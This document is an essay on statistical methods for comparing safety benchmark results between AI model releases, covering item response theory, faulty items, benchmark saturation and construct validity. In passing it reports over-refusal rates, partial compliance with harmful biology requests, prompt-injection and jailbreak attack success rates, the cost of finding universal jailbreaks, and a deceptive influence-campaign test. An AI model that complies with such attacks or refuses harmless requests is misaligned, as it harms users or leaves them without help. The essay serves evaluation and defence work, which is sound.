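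Safety comparisons usually use prompts that are too easy to separate the models well, since frontier models pass nearly everything. If models A and B have true harm rates of 2% and 1%, a one-sided test with 80% power needs 1,824 prompts per model to detect the difference. If the company found prompts that were just as discriminating but had a difficulty halfway between the two models' abilities, A would fail about 59% of them and B about 41%, and 100 prompts per model would be enough.

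No other method described so far saves that much, but the calculation holds only if the harder prompts measure the same trait as the easy ones. A model could be better than its predecessor at refusing plain requests and worse at resisting elaborate jailbreaks. The hard prompts would then give a precise measure of jailbreak resistance, but not of how well the model refuses plain requests.

### Short tests built from safety benchmarks

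In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest study of this kind on safety evaluations. They gave eight benchmarks with 5,255 items to 192 models, from small open ones to commercial ones, and collected one response per item from each model. The three benchmarks that matter most here are HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal. They fitted each benchmark separately because the suite does not seem to measure a single trait.

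Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had thousands of items but fewer than 200 models to estimate them from. If an item happens to split the models perfectly, with every model above some ability passing and every model below it failing, the best-fitting value of a, the item's discrimination, is infinite. They therefore regularised the fit by adding prior distributions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. To check the result, they divided the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. The items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench without regularisation, compared with 68% and 76% with it. Even with regularisation, the items that look best do so partly by chance, for the same reason that significant results from tests with low statistical power exaggerate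 the effect.

The researchers then built adaptive tests, which start with a rough guess at a model's ability, give the model the most informative item for that guess, update the guess from the response, and repeat. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones, using 1 to 3% of the items in the whole benchmark. With 25 items, the reduction in error fell to 4 to 21%, and with 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

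The remaining error is large for comparing model releases. One of the fixed 25-item tests predicted scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, with an error of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for random items. That is accurate enough to detect that a model has gone badly wrong during training, but far too inaccurate to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 2%.

A result from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looks much more encouraging, but most of the model pairs they compared are nothing like two successive releases. Among the 134 models with complete data, they found that a 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs on at least one of eight benchmarks. The models range from about a billion parameters to about a trillion, and this wide range makes pairs easier to distinguish, which is the reverse of range restriction. The test also has eight chances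 to distinguish each pair, because a difference on any one benchmark counts.

The 41 pairs that the test couldn't separate are more relevant. Of these, 24 were snapshots or size variants from the same vendor, and 17 were pairs from different vendors. Only about 7% of all possible pairs among the 192 models share a developer, so same-vendor pairs are heavily over-represented among the failures. If the smaller group had a similar mix, the test would still have separated roughly 96% of same-vendor pairs, but many of those pairs also differed widely, such as Meta's Llama models with one billion and 70 billion parameters.

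The two models in each of the 41 pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, and every pair disagreed on at least 284. Two models can therefore have nearly the same score but fail on quite different items, which matters to anyone whose product attracts one kind of request more than another.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, studied six benchmarks with between 29 and 82 models each. They measured how unequal the items' discriminations are with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A high value means that a few items do most of the separating, so choosing items carefully should pay off. To test this, they compared the ranking of ten held-out models on a short test with the ranking on the full benchmark. The table shows how many adaptive items it took to reach a rank correlation of 0.90,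 and the correlation from the same number of random items:

| Benchmark | Items | Variation in discrimination | Adaptive items needed | Random items, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.78 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.73 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 0.93 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |
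| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.86 |

The saving on AIR-Bench 2024, a set of adversarial prompts, is large, but how much a benchmark's items vary in discrimination doesn't predict well how much adaptive selection will help. SimpleSafety has the most uniform items, yet adaptive selection clearly helped there. On HarmBench, random items did just as well. On SafetyBench, where the variation is high, adaptive selection led early but then fell behind. Random items reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues accept that their measure is an incomplete guide. A company would have to try both methods on its own benchmark.

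Even with a rank correlation of 0.90, about one pair of models in seven is in the wrong order if the scores roughly follow a normal curve. These will mostly be the pairs with the closest scores.

Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that item response theory can tell apart models whose scores bunch near 100%. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ran from 1.19 to 6.06. That spread is easy to overinterpret. Ordinary scores already separate a model that scores 95.7% on 1,000 items from one that scores 99.9%, since the first fails 43 items and the second fails one. The ability scale widens the gaps between scores near 100%, but it also widens the uncertainty. One failure in 1,000 is compatible with a harm rate anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180.

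### Items that the better models fail

Item 6 in the small table has negative discrimination, meaning that the models with the best overall scores tend to fail it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is suspicious. Summarizing a benchmark with one average score assumes that a single trait explains the results. If so, a model with more of that trait is more likely to pass each item, so each item should correlate positively with the total score. A negative correlation means that the item is faulty, the benchmark measures more than one trait, or the result is due to chance.

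Truong and colleagues used this and two related statistics to flag items in nine benchmarks of ability and safety, then had experts inspect the flagged items. Up to 84% of these had evident flaws, such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or bad grading. Such flaws can greatly change a model's rank. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after other researchers corrected GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

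Land and Bikel developed a more elaborate detector from the four-parameter model. They first estimated each model's ability from items that behaved normally. They then fitted every item twice, once assuming that an extremely able model would always match the benchmark's official answer and once assuming that it never would. They flagged an item if the second fit was better. Of 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong official answer or no single right one, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Precision among the 200 most suspicious items was 95% when they excluded those with no single right answer.

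The simpler statistic does nearly as well at the top of the ranking. When items were ranked from the lowest item-rest correlation up, 98% of the first 100 had wrong official answers, the same as with the new method, and 88% of the first 200 did. A company with time to review 100 items could therefore do the ranking in a spreadsheet. These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which judged whether each official answer was wrong by weighing other models' arguments. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models didn't change the result for the first 100 items, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that the models might share blind spots.

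Most of their benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of several responses, so the results apply only loosely to tests of a model's own behaviour. They flagged 164 of the 3,158 items they analysed in five safety subsets, about 5%. If a refusal benchmark had wrong scoring rules for 5% of its prompts, those prompts alone could account for a one-point gap between two models.

Not every faulty item has negative discrimination. One safety item asks how to beat one's wife at checkers, and both available responses refuse to help as if the question were about violence. Land and Bikel caught it because the models' answers were tied. They also examined items that every model got wrong. Such items have no discrimination, but unanimous disagreement with the official answer is suspicious.

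In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) flag items as possibly faulty when a small model passes them and a larger model from the same family fails them. This avoids having to rank models from different companies. It works for mathematics and general knowledge, where larger models are usually better, but it has no obvious counterpart in safety, because a larger model isn't necessarily safer. And if a company discarded every item that its old model passed and its new one failed, it would delete the evidence that the new model was worse.

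Automatic deletion can also remove sound questions. Land and Bikel found a few among those they flagged in an exam written by experts. Weaker models answered these at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. Something similar could happen in a safety test if a harmful request is written in an obscure cipher. Weak models would pass because they can't decode it, while strong models would decode it and some of them would comply. The item would have negative discrimination even though it would be one of the most important in the benchmark. Land and Bikel treat their list as a queue for review, not as a set of corrections, and a safety tester should do the same.

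With only two models, the review can be short. In the running example, A and B together failed on nine prompts, and a person could read all the responses in an afternoon. The reviewer shouldn't know which model wrote which response, because it would be easy to excuse failures by the model they hope will win. Since a lenient judge may have missed some failures, the reviewer should also check a random sample of the passes.

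### Choosing items for a model that doesn't exist yet

One objection to the company using item statistics from past models on its next model is that there are too few past models. Psychologists often calibrate a test on thousands of people. With 12 models, an item with no real discrimination could easily show a correlation anywhere between −0.58 and 0.58. With 192 models, the range is about −0.14 to 0.14. Land and Bikel tested their detector with fewer models, and its precision in the first 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

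Simpler statistics help somewhat when few models have been tested. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) had only nine reference models. In three of four categories, versions of item response theory with more parameters fitted the existing data better than the one-parameter version but predicted new responses worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, with many more models, rejected the one-parameter version on all eight benchmarks using a test of fit. But on seven of the eight, it did better under a stricter criterion that penalises extra parameters. A company with results from a dozen models should probably use item-rest correlations or the one-parameter version, and read the items that are flagged.

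The models also share training data and methods, and some are near-copies of each other, so 192 models supply less information than 192 independent test-takers would. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 36 models from Alibaba and 19 from Mistral. An item could look highly discriminating merely because one company's models answer in a different style from the rest. Land and Bikel reduced the problem by choosing models so that no two sets of results had a correlation of 0.8 or more, but they say their effective number of models is still below 114.

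Some evidence suggests that no single company's models have an outsized effect on the estimates. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* left out one developer at a time from a group of 122 models that had answered 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and the estimates of difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable. That is reassuring for an exam, but a safety benchmark might behave differently because companies deliberately make different choices about what their models should refuse. Statistics for the whole group can also miss an item that is unfair to one developer's models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026), which proposes a faster way to find bad items, leaves such cases out of its scope.

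The most serious objection is that the next model will be outside the ability range of the old ones. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) tested this by setting aside the best 14 of 70 models. Items that separated the other 56 well often failed to separate the best 14, and some items that every weaker model had failed were useful for separating the stronger ones. When the researchers split the models at random instead, items that separated the models in one group also tended to do so in the other, so the earlier mismatch came from the difference in ability. They also tried a published set of 100 items per benchmark, chosen with item response theory. It ranked up to 12% of model pairs in the opposite order from the full benchmark, and these reversals were more common among the better models.

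Those were tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the models are now old. But neither safety study answers the objection, because both checked their short tests on models held out at random. A random split leaves some of the best models in the calibration group, whereas a company about to release its safest model yet has no comparable models to calibrate on. The 192 models don't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results don't show that the same items will stay informative for future models. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating difficulty and discrimination as fixed properties of an item.

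Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, give a similar warning about their own method, which picks about 5% of a benchmark's items and predicts the full score from them. It outperformed other methods on models like those used to pick the items. But its predictions were too low for the best models and too high for the worst, and a much better model might pass every selected item. A method that adds a statistical correction did better on models stronger than those used to pick the items. Careful selection may gain little even when the models don't change. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared two ways of choosing the most informative items and found that, for any number of items, neither reliably beat random selection at recovering the full ranking. The paper attributes this to the ranking it used as a target, not to the selection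 method.

A company can test this objection on its own data by choosing items using models released before a cutoff date, then checking whether those items separate the models released afterwards. It can also refit the item statistics after every release, so that the calibration group always includes the latest predecessor. To favor informative items and still get an unbiased estimate of the harm rate on the full set, it can draw prompts at random, give informative ones a higher chance of selection, and weight the results to correct for this, as in importance sampling. If the older models poorly predict which items are informative for the new ones, the estimate will be less precise but still unbiased.

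A short test is designed to reproduce the full benchmark's score at lower cost, though, which doesn't help with a close comparison. Even if ten items predicted the HarmBench score perfectly, the predicted score would still have the sampling error of 400 prompts. A company comparing two releases can easily run all 400. It needs more items near the two models' level of ability, and someone has to write them because statistics on existing items can't produce new ones.

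## Recognising a saturated benchmark and replacing it

Before writing harder items, a company should find out why its models' scores on the existing ones are so close. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models and those models score near its ceiling. They call it stagnated when the models are inseparable but still score well below the ceiling. Faulty scoring or too few items can also make models look alike, and harder items won't necessarily fix either problem.

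### Four causes of similar scores

Two models may both be at a true ceiling, meaning they almost never fail on this kind of prompt. To check, a tester can write new prompts of the same kind and run both models on them, along with a model known to be less safe, as in a non-inferiority test. The ceiling is real if the two models still pass nearly everything and the less safe one doesn't.

Wrong scoring rules lower the maximum score. If the rule is wrong for 5% of the items, a perfect model scores 95%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes a test of whether an agent asks the user to confirm before actions such as purchases. ChatGPT agent did so in 91.0% of cases, and two versions of an earlier agent, Operator, did so in 90.8% and 92.1%. The three seem to have hit the same limit. OpenAI found that a large share of ChatGPT agent's failures were scoring errors. Evaluators can check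 for these errors by reading the failures, starting with the items that all the best models fail. A wrong answer key can also make a better model look worse. ChatGPT agent scored below another OpenAI model, o3, on a set of factual questions, partly because its more thorough research had turned up possible errors in the key.

Models can also cluster well below the ceiling because they share a real weakness. In the results that Akhtar and colleagues collected, the five best models on LiveBench, a regularly updated general test, scored within 1.1 points of each other at around 79%. If reviewers confirm that the failures are genuine, the benchmark can still show improvement and is worth keeping in case a later model scores well above the others. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, as a benchmark where this happened.

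Finally, the benchmark may have too few items, which an equivalence test can check. If the interval for the difference between two models includes zero but extends beyond the chosen margin, the benchmark is too small to show whether the models differ or are equivalent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applied an equivalence test to human ratings of open-ended answers and found that all 28 pairs of top-scoring models were equivalent to within five percentage points. That margin may suit ratings of quality, but it is far too wide for harm rates near 1%.

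### A saturation index and what it assumes

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number, using the best score on a benchmark's leaderboard (s₁) and the fifth best (s₅):

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the two scores, measured in standard errors. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation and close to 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 to 0.9 high and one of 0.9 or above very high. The index doesn't measure how close the scores are to 100%, so a reader has to check separately whether a benchmark such as LiveBench, which gets 0.99, is saturated or has only stagnated.

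The index depends heavily on n_eff, the effective number of items, which Akhtar and colleagues set by default to the square root of the actual number. Suppose the best model scores 98% and the fifth best 96% on 1,000 items. The default n_eff is about 32, which gives a standard error of 4.3 points, an R of 0.47 and an index of 0.80 (high saturation). Setting n_eff to 1,000 instead gives a standard error of 0.76 points, an R of 2.6 and an index of 0.001 (very low saturation).

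The default therefore treats 1,000 items as only as informative as 32 independent ones. Few benchmarks are likely to be that repetitive. On DROP, the reading test with heavy clustering, Miller's correction left an effective sample size of about 1,000, whereas the square root would leave 98. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating the results, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. That is a practical reason for shrinking the differences in size, but it isn't evidence of how closely related the items are.

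The effect is visible in their five worked examples. The last column recalculates the gap as if every item were independent:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index | Gap in standard errors, counting every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
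| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

Neither method can distinguish the leading models on MATH-500 or LiveBench. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, counts as highly saturated, but the gap between its leading models is probably real unless its items are strongly related. If five models were equally good, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would exceed 2.7 standard errors only about one time in 20.

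The study's main result, that 29 of 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, depends on the choice of effective sample size, n_eff. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items instead, the benchmarks' order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 stayed in the same band. Fifteen of the 29 have an index between 0.7 and 0.9, and the formula implies that, with the full item count, any of these would stay in that band only if it had fewer than 12 items. The index is therefore useful for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but its labels shouldn't be used to decide whether to retire one. A company with item-level results can improve on the study's choice of n_eff by estimating it from the design effect.

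Akhtar and colleagues also looked for properties that protect a benchmark from saturation. They found no sign that keeping the test set private helps, but only four of the 60 benchmarks are private, which is too few to show whether it does. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. This is plausible, although Akhtar and colleagues caution that age may still explain part of the difference. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, but this is partly guaranteed by the formula for the saturation index. The same scores of 98% and 96% give an index of 0.93 with 100 items and 0.50 with 10,000.

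Only one of the 60 benchmarks, AIR-Bench, plainly tests for harmful behaviour. TruthfulQA comes close, but most of the others test knowledge, reasoning, language or programming. The study therefore can't show how quickly safety benchmarks saturate.

### Safety tests that have reached the ceiling

Some safety benchmarks have saturated. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety and found mean pass rates of 92 to 94% on three of its datasets: SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful prompts in XSTest. The mean on HarmBench was 67%. The researchers point out that the three datasets are saturated relative to the models tested and may still measure weaker models well.

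OpenAI replaced its standard test of disallowed requests in July 2025. ChatGPT agent had scored 100% in six of the test's eight categories and at least 98.8% in the other two, and OpenAI reported that it performed on par with o3. OpenAI judged that the test no longer gave a useful signal about small changes and introduced its Production Benchmarks, which consist of longer and harder conversations. On these, ChatGPT agent beat o3 in all 11 categories, by 0.7 to 14.5 points. The old test had therefore failed to show a difference between the models that existed at least on harder material.

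With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two tests that recent models had saturated. Both measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. OpenAI's current tests, introduced with GPT-5.6, may soon be saturated too. On attacks hidden in outside content, robustness has already risen from 96.23% to 99.79%.

On a test of dangerous abilities, a score at the ceiling is bad news. Anthropic tests whether a model could run a deceptive influence campaign on simulated social media, using a version of the model with much of its safety training left out. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Claude Opus 5. These scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with its more serious level of risk, but it classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The test appeared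 saturated and no longer clearly distinguished levels of ability near the threshold. Its targets were also simulated users, so it can't show whether real people would be persuaded.

The second reason is fair. The first is less reassuring, because a model that reaches the top of a test of dangerous abilities may be well above the threshold. "Inconclusive" here means that the test can no longer rule out the danger. OpenAI was more cautious with ChatGPT agent. It lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but still applied the safeguards for that level of risk.

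When such tests saturate, companies fall back on other evidence, which may be thin. METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company's models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged that model's ability to automate research mainly from a survey of 16 employees.

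### Why a replacement test favours the new model

A company that replaces a saturated benchmark needs prompts that models still fail, and it can find them most easily among the failures of its current model, A. In an earlier example, A scored zero on a benchmark made up only of its own failures, while an equally safe model, B, scored about 98%. Part of that gap is regression to the mean, because A failed some of the prompts by chance and would pass them on another try. The rest comes from A's weaknesses that B doesn't share.

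Suppose the company has a pool of 10,000 prompts. Each model always fails on its own random 1% of them and has a 1% chance of failing on any other prompt. Both models then have a harm rate of about 2%, but their expected scores depend on how the company selects the prompts:

| Prompts in the new benchmark | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A's failures, with A's original responses | 0% | 98% |
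| A's failures, after running A again | 49% | 98% |
| Prompts that either model failed, after running both again | 74% | 74% |
| New prompts from the same source | 98% | 98% |

Running A again removes the effect of bad luck and halves the gap. The remaining 49 points come from A's persistent weaknesses, so more runs won't remove them.

OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra card that its fixed set of jailbreaks puts earlier models at this disadvantage. The card's 95% confidence intervals don't account for it, so a reader can't tell how much of Astra's lead comes from the choice of prompts. The same problem may affect the Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI also built around existing models' weak spots. If the test cases included o3's failures, they would account for part of ChatGPT agent's lead.

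The cleanest remedy is to use new prompts from a source unrelated to either model. Results on new prompts can differ considerably from results on old ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new safety prompts automatically, and models' scores on them had a correlation of 0.73 with their average scores on older, fixed refusal tests. Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The drawback is that a safe model will pass nearly all the new prompts, so the new benchmark may be saturated too.

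Holding back a source of prompts during training, as OpenAI did for half of its jailbreaks, doesn't remove the selection bias if that source was also aimed at older models. Adaptive attackers avoid much of this bias because they aim their attacks at whichever model is being tested. OpenAI ran a multi-turn test with adaptive attackers it had not used in training, and Astra improved there too. That improvement is better evidence of progress than Astra's score on the fixed set.

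Selecting prompts that either A or B failed treats the two models equally, as the table shows. But the company must first run both models on the whole pool, which already gives it an unbiased comparison. The smaller set is mainly useful for follow-up work that is too expensive to do on every prompt, such as expert review. It also becomes biased when a third model is added, because that model's failures were not used to select the prompts.

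Another option is to select prompts using a model older than the two being compared. Anthropic did this in its browser test, where testers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. The comparison is fair as long as the later models are about equally related to the old one.

Anthropic handles the problem differently on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. Gray Swan collects the attacks in public competitions, where participants often tailor them to particular models, so those models tend to score worse. Anthropic now reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions. This removes the most obvious unfairness, but it can also exclude the predecessor that readers most want to compare with the new model.

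### Making differences visible again

The usual way to make a saturated benchmark distinguish between models again is to use harder items, but the models may rank differently on them. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker to insert malicious instructions into coding tasks. Its attacks succeeded in 9.3% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.7% against Opus 5 with reasoning switched on. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5. In both tests, a safety filter passed most of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the reversal can't be attributed purely to a difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The stronger attacker also succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1 and in all 40 for Opus 5, so by that measure the harder test is already saturated at the opposite end.

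An over-refusal test can also reveal differences between models that all score high on refusal. On SSP-Bench, models in the Qwen 3.5 family gave safe responses to 98 to 99% of harmful prompts but helped with only 78 to 84% of harmless borderline ones. A successor that kept the same safety score and helped with 95% of the harmless prompts would be clearly better, but the refusal test would not show the improvement.

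Grading failures by severity gives more information about each one, so the same prompts can show a difference that pass/fail results don't. Suppose model A fails on eight of 400 prompts and model B fails on four others. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.39. Now suppose a judge rates severity from 0 to 4 and gives all of A's failures a 4 and all of B's a 1. An exact test that compares the total severity with the totals from randomly swapping the two models' results on each prompt gives a p-value of about 0.01.

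Real failures will rarely divide so neatly, and the benefit of graded scoring depends on whether the grades reflect actual harm. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research requests, found that nine of 18 frontier models partly complied with requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. Pass/fail scoring of refusals misses this pattern. But the study couldn't show whether the partial answers would meaningfully help someone making a weapon. Adding up severity scores also means deciding how many minor failures equal one serious one. And a graded scale can still saturate, as Anthropic's 32-point scale for influence campaigns did.

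Repeated attempts can magnify small differences. If a model fails each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Two models with failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are half a percentage point apart after one attempt. After 100 attempts per scenario, they would have failed at least once in 63% and 39% of scenarios, a gap of 24 points. After 1,000 attempts, the figures are almost 100% and 99%, and the difference has nearly disappeared.

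Anthropic's results on the Gray Swan benchmark show the same effect. The attack success rates were 0.1% for Fable 5.1 and 0.4% for Opus 5 after one attempt, and 1.0% and 4.8% after 15. But the benchmark has only 37 scenarios, and more attempts don't make up for a narrow range of scenarios. A tester who chooses the number of attempts after seeing the results could also pick the number that shows the largest gap. OpenAI avoids this in its test with adaptive attackers by plotting the success rate against the number of attempts.

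Cost-based measures report how much an attacker would have to spend, instead of a percentage. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

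The cost of breaking a model has no natural upper limit, and it is easier to relate to real attackers than a refusal rate. But the testing budget limits how high a cost can be measured. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, much like the bound from a test with no failures, so the leaderboard doesn't show which of the two strongest models is more secure. One could cost $15,000 to break and the other $1 million. Two successive models from a careful company would probably both receive only a lower bound.

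The estimates also depend on the attacker. FAR.AI assumed an attacker with little expertise who used FAR.AI's toolkit. It found that, for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. As attack tools improve and computing gets cheaper, the cost of breaking an unchanged model will fall. A company would therefore have to test both models with the same toolkit at the same prices, rather than compare a new estimate with one published a year earlier.

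Graded severity and repeated attempts seem the best starting points for comparing two consecutive releases, because the company can apply both to prompts it already has. Harder items offer more room for improvement but introduce the selection bias. Cost-based measures are better suited to comparing different companies' products.

### When to retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers set rules for revising or retiring a test when they create it. One simple rule for comparing two models on pass/fail items comes from McNemar's exact test, which can show a significant difference only if the models got different results on at least six prompts. If the older model failed five or fewer prompts, the newer one can't show a significant improvement even by passing everything. Five failures correspond to a score of 98.75% on a benchmark of 400 prompts and 99.5% on one of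 1,000.

A test that can't show an improvement may still detect a decline. If model A passed all 400 prompts and model B's true harm rate were 2%, B would have about an 80% chance of failing at least six, which is enough for a statistically significant difference. A company should therefore stop citing a saturated safety test as evidence of progress but keep running it. OpenAI does something similar when it checks each new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

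The company should also say why it dropped a test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) observes that developers may leave out a benchmark because of saturation, cost or strategy. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether the test was saturated or the new model did badly on it. Publishing scores on both the old and new tests for one release would largely remove this doubt.

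Regulators have less freedom to change tests. Akhtar and Reuel warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation may go out of date faster than officials can revise them. They consider a saturated benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because it creates false confidence that the question is settled. A rule that specifies the harm and the smallest change a test must be able to detect would stay useful longer than one that specifies the benchmark.

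## Checking that the score measures one thing

A rule that names a harm works only if the benchmark's score measures that harm. In testing, a construct is the attribute a score is meant to measure, and a score has construct validity if it measures that attribute. More or harder prompts don't guarantee this, because even a precise average of two unrelated tendencies will mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of one.

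### How an average can hide a change

Suppose a benchmark has 200 prompts about self-harm and 200 about weapons. Model A fails 12 self-harm prompts and two weapons prompts, while model B fails two self-harm prompts and 12 weapons prompts. Both models score 96.5%. But within each area, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.013 or less, regardless of how many prompts both models fail. B is probably safer than A on self-harm and more dangerous on weapons, and the overall score shows neither difference.

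The same thing can happen in published results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores on difficult prompts in eight categories. The unweighted average is 93.1% for GPT-5.5 and 93.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score for gore fell from 80.0% to 70.8%, while the score for extremism rose from 92.5% to 96.2%. OpenAI doesn't publish the average, and it points out the result for gore. The gore category may be small, though. All its scores in the table are consistent with a set of 65 prompts, in which case GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed six more prompts than GPT-5.5.

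An average can also reward a model for refusing more of everything. Suppose a suite has three tests of harmful requests and one of over-refusal. Model A refuses 80% of the harmful requests in each test and helps with 70% of the harmless ones, so its average is 77.5%. Model B refuses 90% of the harmful requests and helps with 50% of the harmless ones, so its average is 80%. A model that refused every request would average 75%.

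Tests of whether a model can recognise danger have a similar weakness. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. The main metric, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculated that a model answering "unsafe" every time would have an F1 of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models tested. On balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the same strategy would score 0.5, no better than guessing.

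### How many traits the scores reflect

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why models' scores on different tests are correlated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to the estimated abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

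Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks largely measure the same behaviour. Both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, on which a high score means the model answers harmless requests. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01). An equal-weight average of the eight benchmarks would therefore count refusal several times and partly cancel it out.

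The contextual harm factor looks less secure. It rests mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which have a correlation of 0.58. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so it should group with HarmBench. But AdvBench and Health-ORSC are both scored by searching responses for set phrases, whereas AI judges score all four benchmarks in the refusal group. The factor may partly reflect that difference in scoring. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept that their data can't cleanly settle whether there are two factors or three, and that their names for the factors aren't validated constructs.

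A single benchmark can also mix several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examined the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items, having set aside three saturated HELM Safety datasets. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted item response models to the rest and tried to predict the hidden ones, repeating this with five random splits. They measured the errors with log-loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual result), so lower is better. The last column converts each log-loss back to a probability:

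| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits | 0.255 | 77% |

The three traits correspond to direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The seven traits correspond to HarmBench's harm topics. The three-trait model beat the best one-trait model in all five splits, so a single tendency to refuse doesn't fully explain the results.

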